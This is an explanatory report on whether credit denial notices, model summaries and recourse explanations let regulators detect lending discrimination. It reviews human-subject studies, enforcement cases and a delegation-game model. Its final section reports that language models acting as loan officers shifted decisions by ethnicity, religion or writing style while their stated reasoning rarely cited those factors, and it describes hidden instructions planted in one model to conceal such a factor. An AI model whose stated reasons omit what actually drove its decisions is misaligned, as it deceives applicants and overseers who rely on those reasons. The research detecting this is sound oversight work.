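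Testers can also create the comparison themselves. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan with résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with White-sounding names were more likely to get an interview than those with African-American-sounding names. Any of the employers could have given a rejected applicant a respectable reason, and might have believed it.

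Disparate impact is even harder to see, because it is a difference in outcomes between groups. In the invented example below, the lender refuses half of the applicants from low-scoring postcodes and nobody else. Everyone it refuses gets the same letter, which lists postcode, card utilization, recent inquiries and length of credit history.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
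| Live in a low-scoring postcode | 100 | 600 |
| Refused | 50 | 300 |
| Refusal rate | 5% | 30% |
| Reasons in the letters | The same four | The same four |

The letters don't state the applicant's ethnicity. Even if an overseer could sort them by group, the only difference would be that one pile is six times as large as the other. A lender that refused 5 percent of both groups would produce the same two piles if it had 6,000 applicants from group B. To tell the two lenders apart, the overseer has to count the people who got loans.

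Here the approval rates are 95 and 70 percent, so group B's rate is 0.74 times group A's. Goyal and colleagues cite a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. An overseer can see from the ratio that the lender has a disparity to explain, which none of the 350 letters shows, but can't see whether the lender had a good business reason for using postcodes.

### What a full set of notices could reveal

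An overseer who had every notice a lender sent in a year, and the applicants' files, could learn a good deal more. Some reasons are odd enough to justify a closer look. If hundreds of letters cite the applicant's college or the shops they use, the overseer can ask why the credit model uses that information. A reason that suddenly becomes common may show when the lender changed its model.

The overseer could also check the reasons against the files. A letter might cite recent inquiries when the applicant's credit report shows none. One such letter may result from a clerical error, but hundreds would suggest that the lender is not basing its stated reasons on how it made its decisions.

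An overseer can learn just as much from reasons that never appear. If it has a list of the scorecard's features, it can check for any that no letter mentions. On the fictional scorecard, an applicant can lose 20 points for living in the wrong postcode. If none of 10,000 refusal letters lists postcode, either few applicants lose much from it or something is wrong with how the lender picks reasons. Changing the comparison group or splitting postcode into ten smaller inputs could also keep it out of the letters.

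Each letter also has an address on it. An overseer could map the refusals to see whether they cluster in particular neighborhoods, but would need the number of applicants from each neighborhood to work out a refusal rate.

All of this depends on lenders keeping their records. According to NCLC, the 2026 federal rule left Regulation B's record-keeping requirements unchanged, so an agency can still ask a lender for those records.

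### Would a reader recognize a proxy?

To find bias in the notices, an overseer must also be able to tell when an innocent-looking reason is a proxy. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant predicted whether 20 loan applicants, shown in two rounds of ten, would repay on time. Participants saw a model's prediction for every applicant, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

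The researchers had deliberately made the model biased. They took real loans from the lending site Prosper, whose data do not include gender, and assigned genders so that women appeared more likely to repay late. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's college, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges. In each round, both versions predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

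After the first round, participants rated how fair the model was across genders. Then the researchers told them the model had favored men. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges women mostly attend, while the others in that version got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies. The table shows results for people who saw the charts. The first row for each model compares them with people who didn't, and the other rows show what changed after the disclosure.

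| | Change in fairness rating | Change in share of women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that used gender** | | |
| Charts alone | −0.89 | −13 points |
| Told about the bias | No significant change | +8 points |
| **Model that used college** | | |
| Charts alone | No significant change | −7 points |
| Told about the bias | −0.43 | +7 points |
| Told about the bias and the colleges | −0.66 | +10 points |

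The charts helped people notice the bias when the word "gender" appeared on them. When the bias worked through colleges, people with charts rated the model as no less fair than people without them did. Yet in both versions the charts made participants accept fewer women, so they agreed more with the biased predictions even when they could see the bias. Some participants who saw a women's college marked as a negative mistook the model's bias for information about the school and wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college.

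Recognizing the college was not always enough either. One participant, who had heard about the bias but not which colleges were linked to women, thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college. They were looking for discrimination but did not "quite know how to discern that from these charts". Another wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

Telling people about the bias and the colleges helped, but both facts came from data about groups and were not in the explanation of any single decision. Even so, people who had the charts and the disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, probably because the disclosures mostly undid the harm from the charts.

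A professional examiner should do better than these participants, who were laypeople and did not hear about fairness until halfway through. But an examiner reading denial notices would have less information than the participants had, because the notices have no bar charts and cover only the applicants whom the lender refused.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) found that an innocent-looking explanation made a biased model seem fairer. In the study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. All six errors followed a gender stereotype, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

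The researchers changed only the explanation. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", another saw them on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "wife", and a third saw no highlights. Each set of highlights came from a real model, and the researchers had picked biographies on which the two models agreed.

People who saw the job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for people who saw the gendered words, although the recommendations were identical. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, reports that gendered words also made people reject the AI's advice more often, by 4.5 percentage points. People who saw the gendered words were no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. Accuracy was 59 percent without explanations, 57 percent with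 job-related words and 58 percent with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The gendered words made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than they did men professors. The gap fell to about 10 points with gendered words, but grew with job-related words. It fell because participants became more willing to call any woman a professor, whether or not she was one.

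Looking for suspicious reasons in the notices is an unreliable way to find discrimination. A lender that cites income and credit history will seem fairer than one that cites postcode, even if both refuse the same people. An overseer who relies on the notices would investigate the wrong lender about as readily as the right one, and a lender would attract more attention for disclosing that it uses postcode.

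Readers' existing opinions also matter. *Explaining Models* (2019), an earlier study, used predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the best way to expose a problem with one feature was to state how the prediction would have changed if that feature had been different, for example if the defendant had been White. But this made the predictions seem less fair only to readers who already thought it unfair to use race. Readers who trusted machine learning became more confident in a prediction after reading a general description of how the model worked.

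People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, so innocent-looking reasons are weak evidence that a model is fair.

### What overseers look at instead

The alternatives differ in what they can show and in whether they require records on people who got loans.

| Evidence | What it can show | Needs records of approved applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Notices checked against files | Reasons that are odd, wrong or missing | No |
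| Model file | Which features count, and how heavily | No |
| Validation of reasons | Whether the stated reasons match the model's main factors | No |
| Group statistics | Different approval rates or prices for different groups | Yes |
| Matched comparison | Similar people whom the lender treated differently | Yes |

In January 2025 the CFPB described, without naming the lenders, cases in which federal examiners used several of these. At credit card companies, the examiners found through statistics that Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately worse than White applicants, both in getting a card and in what they paid for it. They traced part of the gap to how the companies had developed or used their scoring models.

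The examiners then built alternative models with the same machine learning algorithm and credit strategy as the lender's own model, but applied openly available tools for reducing bias. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well. A notice could not have shown that such an alternative existed, because it explains a decision made with the model the lender used. The examiners told the companies to search for such alternatives themselves and to document the business need behind any model that produced disparities.

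Examiners at auto lenders did review the notices, but they looked mainly at how the lenders chose the reasons. The lenders had not validated that process, so the examiners couldn't rely on the stated reasons to understand the models. In response, the lenders revised their policies and sent the examiners reports on their tests. The CFPB's account does not quote any of the notices or report that any of them revealed a disparity.

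The Massachusetts case against Earnest shows more clearly what can go wrong inside a lender. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, July 10, 2025) lists inaccurate notices among the alleged violations, all of which Earnest denies. The settlement contains no account of what prompted the investigation, but the allegations draw on the company's written policies, its database and staff chat messages.

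According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest employees who refused an applicant by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including their college's default rate and rank and the type of degree. Various versions of the menu did not include all of these factors. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked one that was.

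Earnest also tried having a model generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who couldn't see why the scoring model had refused the applicant and had to infer the reason.

An overseer who read these letters could therefore have seen a list of ordinary reasons with no mention of the college. That is the worst case for an audit based on notices, because the menu could leave out the factor that the state considered discriminatory. The omission need not have been planned, since someone may have written the menu and not updated it when the models changed. Finding the mismatch required access to both the menu and the models.

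The state also alleges that, until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations on whether to lend and at what price, with no written policy for making or recording these exceptions. An underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, for example. As a result, the state says, some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. It also alleges that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to copy decisions from its earlier refinancing business, so any unfairness in those decisions could have passed into the new model. A letter based on that model might give accurate reasons for a decision without disclosing where the model's weights came from.

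As part of the settlement, Earnest agreed to keep much of what its notices could not provide:

- an inventory of its models, with the training data, parameters, dates of use and results of discrimination tests
- a record for each applicant of the inputs, the prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price and whether the borrower later defaulted
- a way to check the accuracy of each reason on every individual notice

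The company must test its models for discrimination every year, give the state raw data on request, and stop using the college default rate and school rank. The required applicant records would support both group statistics and matched comparisons because they include people who got loans. But they don't explicitly include race or sex, so someone would have to obtain or estimate that information separately. Goyal and colleagues had the same problem with the Prosper borrowers and had to invent genders for them.

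Banks have long had to explain their models to supervisors differently from how they explain decisions to customers. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) contrasts the short reasons in a credit notice with 21 pages of Federal Reserve guidance on managing the risks of models. The guidance asked banks to document their design choices, data sources and assumptions, and to have independent teams challenge the models. It was not binding and dealt with incorrect or misused models in general rather than discrimination. Customers have only the notice to go on, but O'Shaughnessy suggests that internal reviewers are well placed to test whether data might act as a proxy, because they can combine several pieces of inconclusive evidence.

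### One account for the person, another for the authority

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment in the Austrian phone contract case, reports that the customer received an apparently false account of her credit score. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision then accepted that the company had done enough.

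The customer could see that the explanation didn't fit the refusal, but she couldn't find out what had happened. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the customer needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert would also have included a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

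That list would have contained other people's data, so the Vienna court asked about showing such material only to an authority or a court. The Court of Justice went on to require this. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that a trade secret can limit her access but does not in principle rule it out. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts more work for the authorities and further disputes about when and how companies should consult them.

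An authority with a year of other people's scores has some of the data it needs for a matched comparison, which the customer alone could never make. However, the ruling only requires the authority to decide one person's access to information. It doesn't require the authority to look for discrimination or the company to supply refusal rates by group. To investigate more broadly, the authority would have to use its own powers. The Court of Justice of the European Union cites a provision of EU data protection law that lets authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. That power does not depend on a customer's complaint or on a company's claim of secrecy.

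Two laws from 2024 also entitled affected people and authorities to different information. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gave people affected by certain high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other articles let authorities demand technical documentation and training data. Colorado's AI law required companies to tell a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much the AI system had contributed to it. The attorney general could ask to see a company's impact assessments. These are the terms as first adopted, and legislators have since changed both laws.

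The arrangement suits the problem well because each reader has a separate document. But it shares a weakness with US notices. The authority has to request most of its documents, so someone must decide which companies to ask, and customers' complaints are a poor guide when the explanations hide a proxy.

### What are notices worth without the effects test?

The CFPB's work on credit card lenders depended on the effects test, which the 2026 rule removed from Regulation B. Group statistics were the best evidence for finding proxies. They may still help to show intent, but they now carry much less weight under ECOA.

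Notices could still help an overseer find disparate treatment, which remains illegal, because they commit the lender to a stated reason. If that reason is false, the overseer can ask what the lender was hiding. In US employment cases, a court or jury may treat a false explanation as evidence of a discriminatory motive, and the same reasoning could apply to credit. But this evidence would often be weak, as the allegations against Earnest show. An employee who picks the wrong reason because the menu doesn't include the right one has written a false notice without any motive to discriminate.

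The deterrent effect of notices doesn't depend entirely on the law, because some factors would look bad in a letter. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender, who said developers have to ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" This pressure remains after the change in federal law, but only for factors that would appear in the letter under a recognizable name.

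State authorities may still be able to use group evidence. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

The Earnest settlement suggests how the federal change could affect even these states. The Massachusetts Attorney General argued that using the college default rate violated ECOA, and therefore state law, and that it was an unfair practice under the state's own consumer protection law regardless of ECOA. The first argument is now harder to make unless courts reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, but the second does not depend on that reading. A letter that named the applicant's college could therefore still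 give Massachusetts a reason to ask for the model and the approval rates.

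## What does theory say about using a general explanation as an audit?

A lender's model may have hundreds of inputs that interact, so even an authority that has obtained the model works in practice from a shorter description, such as a list of the features that matter most. In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021, last revised May 2024), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess use a mathematical model of a regulator and a lender to study what that description should contain.

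### A regulator who sees only a summary

Economists call this kind of setup a *delegation game*, in which one party lets another make a choice but limits the options. The game has two moves:

1. The regulator picks a few features and sets the weight that each must have in a summary of the lender's model.
2. The lender builds any model it likes, however complex, as long as the summary comes out with those weights.

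The summary is a linear regression, which here means the weighted sum of the chosen features that comes closest to the lender's scores. Many different models have the same summary, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

The lender wants accurate predictions and nothing else. The regulator also wants accuracy, but objects if one group scores lower on average than another:

$$U_{\text{regulator}}=-E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]-\lambda\big(E[f(x)\mid\text{majority}]-E[f(x)\mid\text{minority}]\big)$$

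Here *y* is whether the borrower repays, *f(x)* is the lender's prediction, and λ is how much the regulator cares about the difference, that is, about disparate impact.

Proposition 1 in the paper describes the model the lender will build:

$$\hat f(x)=\underbrace{x_S'\beta}_{\text{set by the regulator}}+\underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{chosen by the lender}}$$

The summarized features are *x*<sub>S</sub>, and β is the list of weights the regulator demands. The remainder *r(x)* is the part of the lender's own preferred model that the summary can't express. The lender uses the demanded weights on the summarized features and keeps the remainder exactly as it would be if there were no regulator.

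The proof is short. The remainder is uncorrelated with the summarized features, so the lender's prediction error splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=E\big[(x_S'\beta-s(x))^2\big]+E\big[(r(x)-(y-s(x)))^2\big]$$

where *s(x)* is the best linear prediction from the summarized features alone. The regulator's demand fixes the first part. A stricter demand can make the lender's predictions worse, but it never changes which remainder makes the second part smallest.

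This can happen without the lender hiding anything, because a lender that follows every instruction still has no reason to fix what nobody asked about.

### Degrees and résumé gaps

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the result with a company that lets a manager build a model to score job applicants. Both want to predict who will do the job well, but the company also wants men and women to get similar scores on average. The model uses only two facts, whether the applicant has a college degree and whether there is a gap in their résumé, and the two are unrelated.

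In this invented example, everyone starts with 60 points, and the manager adds 20 for a degree and subtracts 10 for a gap. Half of the men and half of the women have degrees, but 40 percent of women and 20 percent of men have gaps. The company sees only how the model scores degrees, so that is all it can control.

| Points the company allows for a degree | Women's average | Men's average | Difference |
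|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 68 | 2 |
| 10 | 61 | 63 | 2 |
| 0 | 56 | 58 | 2 |

Gaps lower women's scores by 4 points on average and men's by 2, so a 2-point difference remains whatever the company demands about degrees. The company could also demand a higher average score, but that would raise everyone's score by the same amount.

The company might well think it had a good summary. Degrees account for about 83 percent of the variation in the manager's original scores if equal numbers of men and women apply, but for none of the difference between men and women. A summary based on gaps would describe the scores much less well, but the company could use it to forbid any penalty for gaps, which would remove the difference. If gaps do predict performance, this would also make the scores less accurate.

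The 2-point difference is this hard to remove only because men and women are equally likely to have degrees. If 50 percent of women and 40 percent of men had degrees, the company could equalize the averages by requiring a degree to be worth 20 points, even if degrees hardly mattered for the job. A woman with a gap and no degree would be no better off. Still, a regulator can sometimes use a feature it sees to offset one it doesn't, which helps explain the results on real credit files.

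### Two kinds of summary

Blattner and colleagues compare two ways to choose the features. An *agnostic* summary uses the ones that best describe the model's average behavior, whatever the regulator is worried about. They say that many available explanation tools aim for this. A *targeted* summary uses the features that best describe where the regulator's and the lender's aims diverge. When the regulator is worried about group differences, the two selection rules differ by one letter:

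$$\text{agnostic: }\ \min_{S}\min_\beta E\big[(y-x_S'\beta)^2\big]\qquad\qquad \text{targeted: }\ \min_{S}\min_\beta E\big[(g-x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

Both rules choose a set *S* of a fixed number of features. The agnostic rule chooses the set that best predicts repayment, *y*, and the targeted rule chooses the set that best predicts group membership, *g*. Blattner and colleagues prove that, in this model, the targeted summary is best for the regulator. The proof relies on the simple form of the regulator's penalty. If the penalty grew with the square of the difference, for example, the best features might be those that predict both repayment and group membership.

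A regulator that knows which group each applicant belongs to may not need any predictors. In that case, the best summary is each group's average score, and the regulator can leave the rest of the model alone. These averages are close to the group statistics that CFPB examiners used at credit card companies.

The regulator has to know what it is worried about before it can ask for a targeted summary. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat strong disparities between groups and lopsided patterns of error as signs that a decision maker's aims may differ from the public's. Such signs would create a presumption that the decision maker must disclose more, though it could try to rebut that presumption. A regulator could therefore begin with outcomes and then request a summary aimed at whatever looked wrong.

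It could also avoid summaries by allowing only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues work out when that is better. The regulator should prefer a complex model with a summary if and only if

$$\min_\beta E\big[(f^{L}-f^{R}-x_S'\beta)^2\big]\;<\;\min_\beta E\big[(f^{R}-x_T'\beta)^2\big]$$

where *f*<sup>L</sup> is the lender's ideal model, *f*<sup>R</sup> is the regulator's, *S* is the set of features in the summary, and *T* is the set in the simple model. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary can't capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's own ideal model that a simple model can't capture. Simple models are therefore the better choice when the disagreement is large or hard to summarize, or when simple models predict nearly as well.

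Some disagreements don't require an audit. Suppose a hospital buys a model that decides whom to test for a disease, and the vendor trained it on different patients. If the same symptoms indicate the same risk in both populations, a flexible model with enough data suits both the hospital and the vendor. Restricting it to a few features could create a conflict between them.

### The test on credit files

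Blattner and colleagues then applied the theory to about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80 percent of the files, over 200,000 borrowers, to build the models and the rest to test them. The lender's model was XGBoost, the tree-based method also used in the recourse studies. It used 518 features to predict whether each person would go two years without defaulting. The score did not use race or ethnicity, but to measure the difference, the researchers estimated who belonged to a minority from names and addresses.

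The researchers used the theory to calculate what a lender and a regulator would each choose, without involving real ones. Each summary had five features. To impose a summary, the researchers replaced the weighted sum of the five features in the lender's preferred model with the regulator's weighted sum. They then approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Prediction error |
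|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, unrestricted | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's choice, agnostic summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's choice, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple five-feature model, lender's version | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple five-feature model, regulator's version | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Without restrictions, the lender approved majority applicants about 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The general (agnostic) summary reduced this gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted summary reduced it to almost nothing. A regulator that had only the general summary would still be far better off than one that had nothing, because that summary removed about four-fifths of the gap.

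The general summary probably worked so well because it was similar to the targeted one, with which it shared two of its five features. All five of the general summary's features were also correlated with minority status, with absolute correlations of 0.12 to 0.21, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for the targeted features. The regulator could therefore offset much of the difference through features chosen only because they predicted repayment, as the company could when more women than men had degrees.

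The two summaries differed in ways that make sense. The agnostic summary added signs of past trouble, such as the share of accounts on which the person had ever fallen behind. The targeted summary added signs of access to credit, such as the average limit on the person's cards and whether they had recently been paying their cards off. In the lender's model, a high card limit and paying cards off both lowered the predicted risk of default. Blattner and colleagues' regulator would remove the first benefit and cut the second by about four-fifths.

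The near-zero gap depends on the 85 percent cutoff. With the targeted summary, majority applicants' predicted chance of repayment was still 4 points higher on average than minority applicants', a gap only 0.6 points smaller than with the agnostic summary. Lenders can also use these predictions to set interest rates, so the difference could still cost minority borrowers money.

The restrictions also eliminated the lender's advantage in accuracy over a commercially available credit score. With the targeted summary, the lender's model had a prediction error of 0.1031, the same as the credit score used alone. The lender still predicted better than it would have with a simple five-feature model, which is the comparison the researchers emphasize. The researchers write in their introduction that the simple model reduces the approval gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but in their results the gap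 falls *to* 1.0 or 1.8 points, depending on who chooses the model.

The choice of summary hardly mattered for a second hypothetical regulator, which wanted the score to predict well in a recession. The researchers represented the recession by assuming that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently rejected would all default. The agnostic summary lowered the lender's prediction error in the recession from 0.178 to 0.156, and the targeted summary did no better to three decimal places. The features that predicted default in a recession were much like those that predicted default in general. A general summary is a poor audit only to the extent that the regulator's concern differs from what mainly drives the model.

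### Does the result apply to recourse explanations?

A recourse explanation is neither agnostic nor targeted, and Blattner and colleagues did not study one. Extending their result to recourse takes an argument along these lines:

1. A summary is useful for an audit if it covers the features on which the regulator and the lender disagree.
2. A summary chosen for another purpose may miss those features, even if it describes the model as well as any summary of its length could.
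3. A recourse explanation has yet another purpose, which is to name changes that the applicant can make.
4. A regulator therefore has no reason to expect it to cover the disagreement.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) studies explanations that people can act on without harming themselves and that also serve the decision maker's objectives. An explanation could meet both conditions and still be useless to a regulator.

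The fictional scorecard shows what could go wrong. Applicants lose 20 points for living in a low-scoring postcode, and in the earlier example 10 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B lived in one. Suppose the groups are otherwise alike, and the regulator can set weights only for features that recourse advice might mention, such as card utilization and recent inquiries. The lender would keep the postcode penalty, and group B would still score 10 points lower on average.

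But the credit bureau results give a reason to doubt that recourse explanations would always do this badly. Paying off a card is standard recourse advice and was one of the features in the *targeted* summary. A person can also ask for a higher card limit. The agnostic summary relied more on whether someone had ever paid late, which nobody can undo. On these files, advice about what to change might have pointed to some of the right features by luck. The argument is much stronger for a feature like postcode, which is closely tied to group membership and hard to change.

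Recourse advice can also reveal more than the features it names, because an applicant with a larger postcode penalty has to change more to qualify. An overseer with the applicants' files and thousands of pieces of advice could compare people who differ only in postcode and see that some had to change more. A summary that omits the postcode would not support that comparison.

Another gap in the argument is that Blattner and colleagues' result is about control, while an overseer reading explanations is usually trying to detect a problem. In their setup, the regulator dictates the weights in the summary, but nobody uses denial letters or recourse advice to tell a lender how much card utilization should count. An explanation that works poorly for control could still give an investigator a useful lead.

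Other differences suggest that recourse explanations would do worse than the argument implies. In the theory, the regulator chooses which features to see and the summary is always accurate, whereas with recourse the lender chooses the method and writes the explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) points out that a company in this position can easily manipulate explanation tools to get the output it wants. The paper considers whether a regulator, or a group of users, could catch this by comparing many explanations with the model's predictions. That could work in principle, but only with enough data, because each explanation describes the model only near one case.

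Recourse explanations also arrive late. Unless the regulator generates them for test cases, it will have none until the lender has started refusing people. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that a good time to inspect a model is after the company has trained it but before anyone uses it. The regulator can then judge the model itself, instead of results that depend partly on who applies and how the economy does, and can act before the model harms anyone. They acknowledge that inspecting the model may cost more than checking outcomes.

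Researchers could test the argument on the same credit files by generating recourse advice for everyone the model refused, building a summary from the five features that appeared most often in the advice, and measuring the approval gap that remained. If the gap were close to 0.9 points, recourse advice would be about as good a basis for regulation as a general summary. If it stayed near 4.5 points, controlling those features would have gained the regulator almost nothing.

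## Do language models leave out factors that changed their decisions?

A lender could give each application to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, instead of building a credit model. The language model reads the application as text, writes out its reasoning and ends with an approval or a refusal. The lender gets reasons in plain English without ranking any features, and could copy them into the letter.

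Language models are harder for overseers to check than scorecards. A scorecard has a fixed list of features, so anyone with the points table can look up how many points an applicant lost for their postcode. A language model has no such list, and the applicant's name, spelling or tone could affect the decision as easily as their income. Its stated reasons are more text from the same model and aren't guaranteed to match the factors that changed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a notice deters discrimination only if it gives the real grounds. A lender that copied a language model's reasons into a notice could give false ones without knowing it.

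Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can rely on social stereotypes while writing explanations that never mention them.

### Finding factors that nobody listed

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for what they call "unverbalized biases". They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, so *unverbalized factor* is a more neutral name. It means something that measurably shifts a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as a reason. Their search needs only the model's inputs and outputs:

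1. A separate language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor, such as the applicant's religion. A checking model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways too.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
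4. The search looks at the pairs where the decision flipped, and drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of them. An earlier filter drops factors that the tested model cites that often in ordinary decisions.
5. A statistical test checks whether the flips lean in one direction.

The test in step 5 is *McNemar's test*. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications through a language model, each with a good postcode and a bad one. The decision is the same for 900 of them. Of the other 100, the model approves only the good-postcode version 65 times and only the bad-postcode version 35 times, so the approval rates differ by 3 percentage points. Language models are partly random, so some decisions would flip anyway, but random flips should split about evenly. In its simplest form, the test measures how far the split is from even:

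$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(65-35)^2}{65+35}=9$$

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 3 times in 1,000. But a search that tests many factors will turn up some unlikely results by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of factors they test. With 50 factors, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000, and this fictional result would fail.

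### What moved the loan decisions

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. For the loan task, they wrote 2,500 synthetic applications based on a public dataset and had each model act as a loan officer.

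Few of the proposed factors turned out to be unverbalized. The table follows the loan factors through the search for Claude Sonnet 4.

| What happened to the factor | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| It duplicated another factor | 65 |
| The two versions differed in other ways | 39 |
| Claude often cited it in ordinary decisions | 68 |
| Claude often cited it when the decision flipped | 59 |
| It had no significant effect | 22 |
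| It was an unverbalized factor | 3 |
| **Total proposed** | **256** |

Claude's reasoning openly discussed most of the factors that survived the quality checks. Two of the three exceptions concerned race or ethnicity, and the third concerned religion. Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

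In one such pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about religious affiliation. In its reasoning, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

Another pair involved a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude reasoned that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A letter based on the rejection would say that the income did not fit the occupation. That concern is sensible, so an overseer who hadn't seen the other version would have no reason to question it.

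| Model | Version it approved more often | Difference in approval rate (points) | How often the reasoning cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Error-free English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

Five of the seven models also approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Across all three tasks, every gender or race effect in the search results favored women or minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but did not test this. US credit law disallows religion as a factor, whichever group it helps.

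Errors in English could easily be a proxy for national origin, yet nobody would have put writing style on a scorecard, and an auditor working from a list of disallowed factors would not have tested it. Whether a model mentions writing style also depends on the task. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but it appeared in the reasoning in 79 percent of responses. An overseer can't assume that a model will disclose a factor in one task because it did so in another.

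### Planted biases and a talkative model

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by giving Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to approve or reject applicants because of a particular factor. Half of the instructions told it to keep the factor out of its reasoning, and the other half told it to state the factor openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of all 34 correctly, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks for citations wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor.

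This is good evidence that the search can tell hidden factors from open ones. It is weaker evidence of the search's sensitivity, because the secret instructions were to "always" approve or reject based on the factor, while the natural effects were only a few points.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models. It cited one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. The search flagged 30 factors in the other six models, but only three of those in Grok. It dropped 10 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions.

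Grok's reasoning on loans sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counts a dismissal like this as citing the factor, so Grok can pass even when it wrongly denies that the factor influenced its decision. A denial is still more useful to overseers than no mention at all, because it gives them a factor to test.

The effects are small, averaging 3.4 points and never exceeding 6. Of the 52 reported effects, 17 have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. These intervals probably make the evidence look weaker than it is, because the researchers calculated them with a method designed for two separate groups, even though each application appears in both versions. An effect of 3 points would still mean a net change of about 30 approvals per 1,000 applications.

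A more serious problem is that changing one factor can change others. The quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors across the three tasks, but some faulty pairs probably remained. The applicant in the religion example was named Miguel Garcia and had a Hindu affiliation, an unusual combination that might itself affect a model's decision. A female name might also interact with stereotypes about the applicant's occupation.

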